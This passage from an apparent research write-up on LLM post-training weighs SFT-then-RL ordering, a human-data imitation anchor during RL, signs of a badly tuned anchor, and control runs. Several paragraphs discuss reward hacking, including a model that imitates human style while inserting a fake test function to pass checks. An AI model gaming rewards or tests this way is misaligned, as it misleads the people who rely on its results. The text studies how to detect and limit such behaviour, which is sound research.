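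*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports training on demonstrations first and then switching to RL, based on experiments with up to 889,000 solutions, again from DeepSeek-R1. Methods that mixed the two learned quickly but levelled off early, and some were unstable. One mixed method did best when training started from Qwen's specialised mathematics model, but did worse than plain GRPO when it started from the general-purpose version. The paper recommends switching to RL when the loss on held-out demonstrations has levelled off or has just begun to rise.

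These studies compared ways of teaching models mathematics. They used machine-written demonstrations, measured accuracy with automatic verifiers and did not measure reward hacking. An anchor is instead meant to limit drift, and a developer can train on demonstrations first and still keep an imitation loss during RL. Limozin and colleagues note that mixed training might improve a properly trained SFT model, but they didn't test this. Ding and colleagues started mixed methods from a fully trained SFT model and found that plain RL from the same model worked better. SRFT, one of the mixed methods, did not converge stably from that start. But these methods still relied heavily on the demonstrations to teach the task, so the result is only weak evidence about a lightly weighted anchor.

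For now, the best-supported order is SFT, then RL, with an anchor during RL only if the pilot run shows it is needed. Starting from human data doesn't replace that anchor. In Diplomacy, the agent that began with human imitation and trained without a penalty still drifted from human play.

### Signs of a badly set anchor

When the policy memorises the anchor data, the loss on the anchor examples keeps falling while the loss on held-out human examples rises. A high number of passes through the data is an early warning sign. Yan and colleagues used all 128 demonstrations at each of 600 steps, so the policy saw each demonstration 600 times. This is why they wanted the weight to decay. Increasing γ makes memorisation worse. Using more examples or smaller anchor batches is a better remedy.

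If the proxy reward stops rising early and the independent score is also flat, the anchor may be too strong. The same thing can happen when the responses within nearly every group all pass or all fail. To tell the two apart, a developer can copy the checkpoint and train the copy for perhaps 50 steps with γ set to zero. If the reward starts climbing again, the anchor was holding it back. The developer should still check the new responses, because the anchor may have been preventing reward hacking.

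The easiest failure to miss is a model that copies the human style but keeps hacking the reward, because its text looks more human and the imitation loss improves. An exploit may take up only a few tokens, while style affects the whole response. In a 500-token program, a fake test function of 20 tokens is 4% of the text, and the other 480 tokens can match human code perfectly. Length, phrasing and hacking rate therefore need separate measurements. Hu and colleagues interpret sudden increases in answer length under two preset schedules as reward hacking, but length alone can't establish that, since a maths answer may be longer because it contains more working.

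### Which control runs to include

An experiment with an anchor and one without it can differ for reasons unrelated to the human data. Each of these control runs tests one such explanation:

| Control run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No anchor, with regular checkpoints | The anchor had the same effect as stopping early |
| No anchor, lower learning rate | The anchor only slowed training down |
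| KL penalty, tuned with as many trials | Any pull towards the starting model would have worked |
| Anchor data added to SFT, then plain RL | The data taught the model something useful, and the timing didn't matter |
| Responses from the model before RL, on the same prompts | People did not need to write the data |
| Human data on unrelated prompts | Coverage made no difference |

Runs with and without an anchor should be compared at equal true reward and get the same computing budget. Anchor batches take time, so the comparison is unfair to a baseline that could have used that time to train for longer or try more settings.

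The last two comparisons would be unfair if every dataset had the same γ, because the datasets' gradients differ in size. At the start of RL, the average gradient on the model's own responses is zero apart from sampling noise, because the policy already matches the distribution that produced them. Human text has a substantial gradient from the first step, so it pulls much harder at the same γ. Researchers should tune γ separately for each dataset and report the average pull ρ over the run.

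The baseline also needs testing before anyone compares against it, as Limozin and colleagues' experience shows. They confirmed their repairs by training the same SFT model in two independent codebases and checking that the losses, gradient norms and final scores agreed. An anchored run can be tested in a similar way: it should reproduce plain RL when γ is zero, and it should match ordinary SFT on the anchor data, run in separate software, when the reward term is switched off.

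If the budget covers only two controls, the most informative are a run without an anchor and a run anchored to the model's own earlier responses. The run without an anchor can show whether a saved checkpoint would have done just as well, and the other can show whether the developer needs to pay people to write anything. Each control should have at least three random seeds, because one lucky run could otherwise decide the result.
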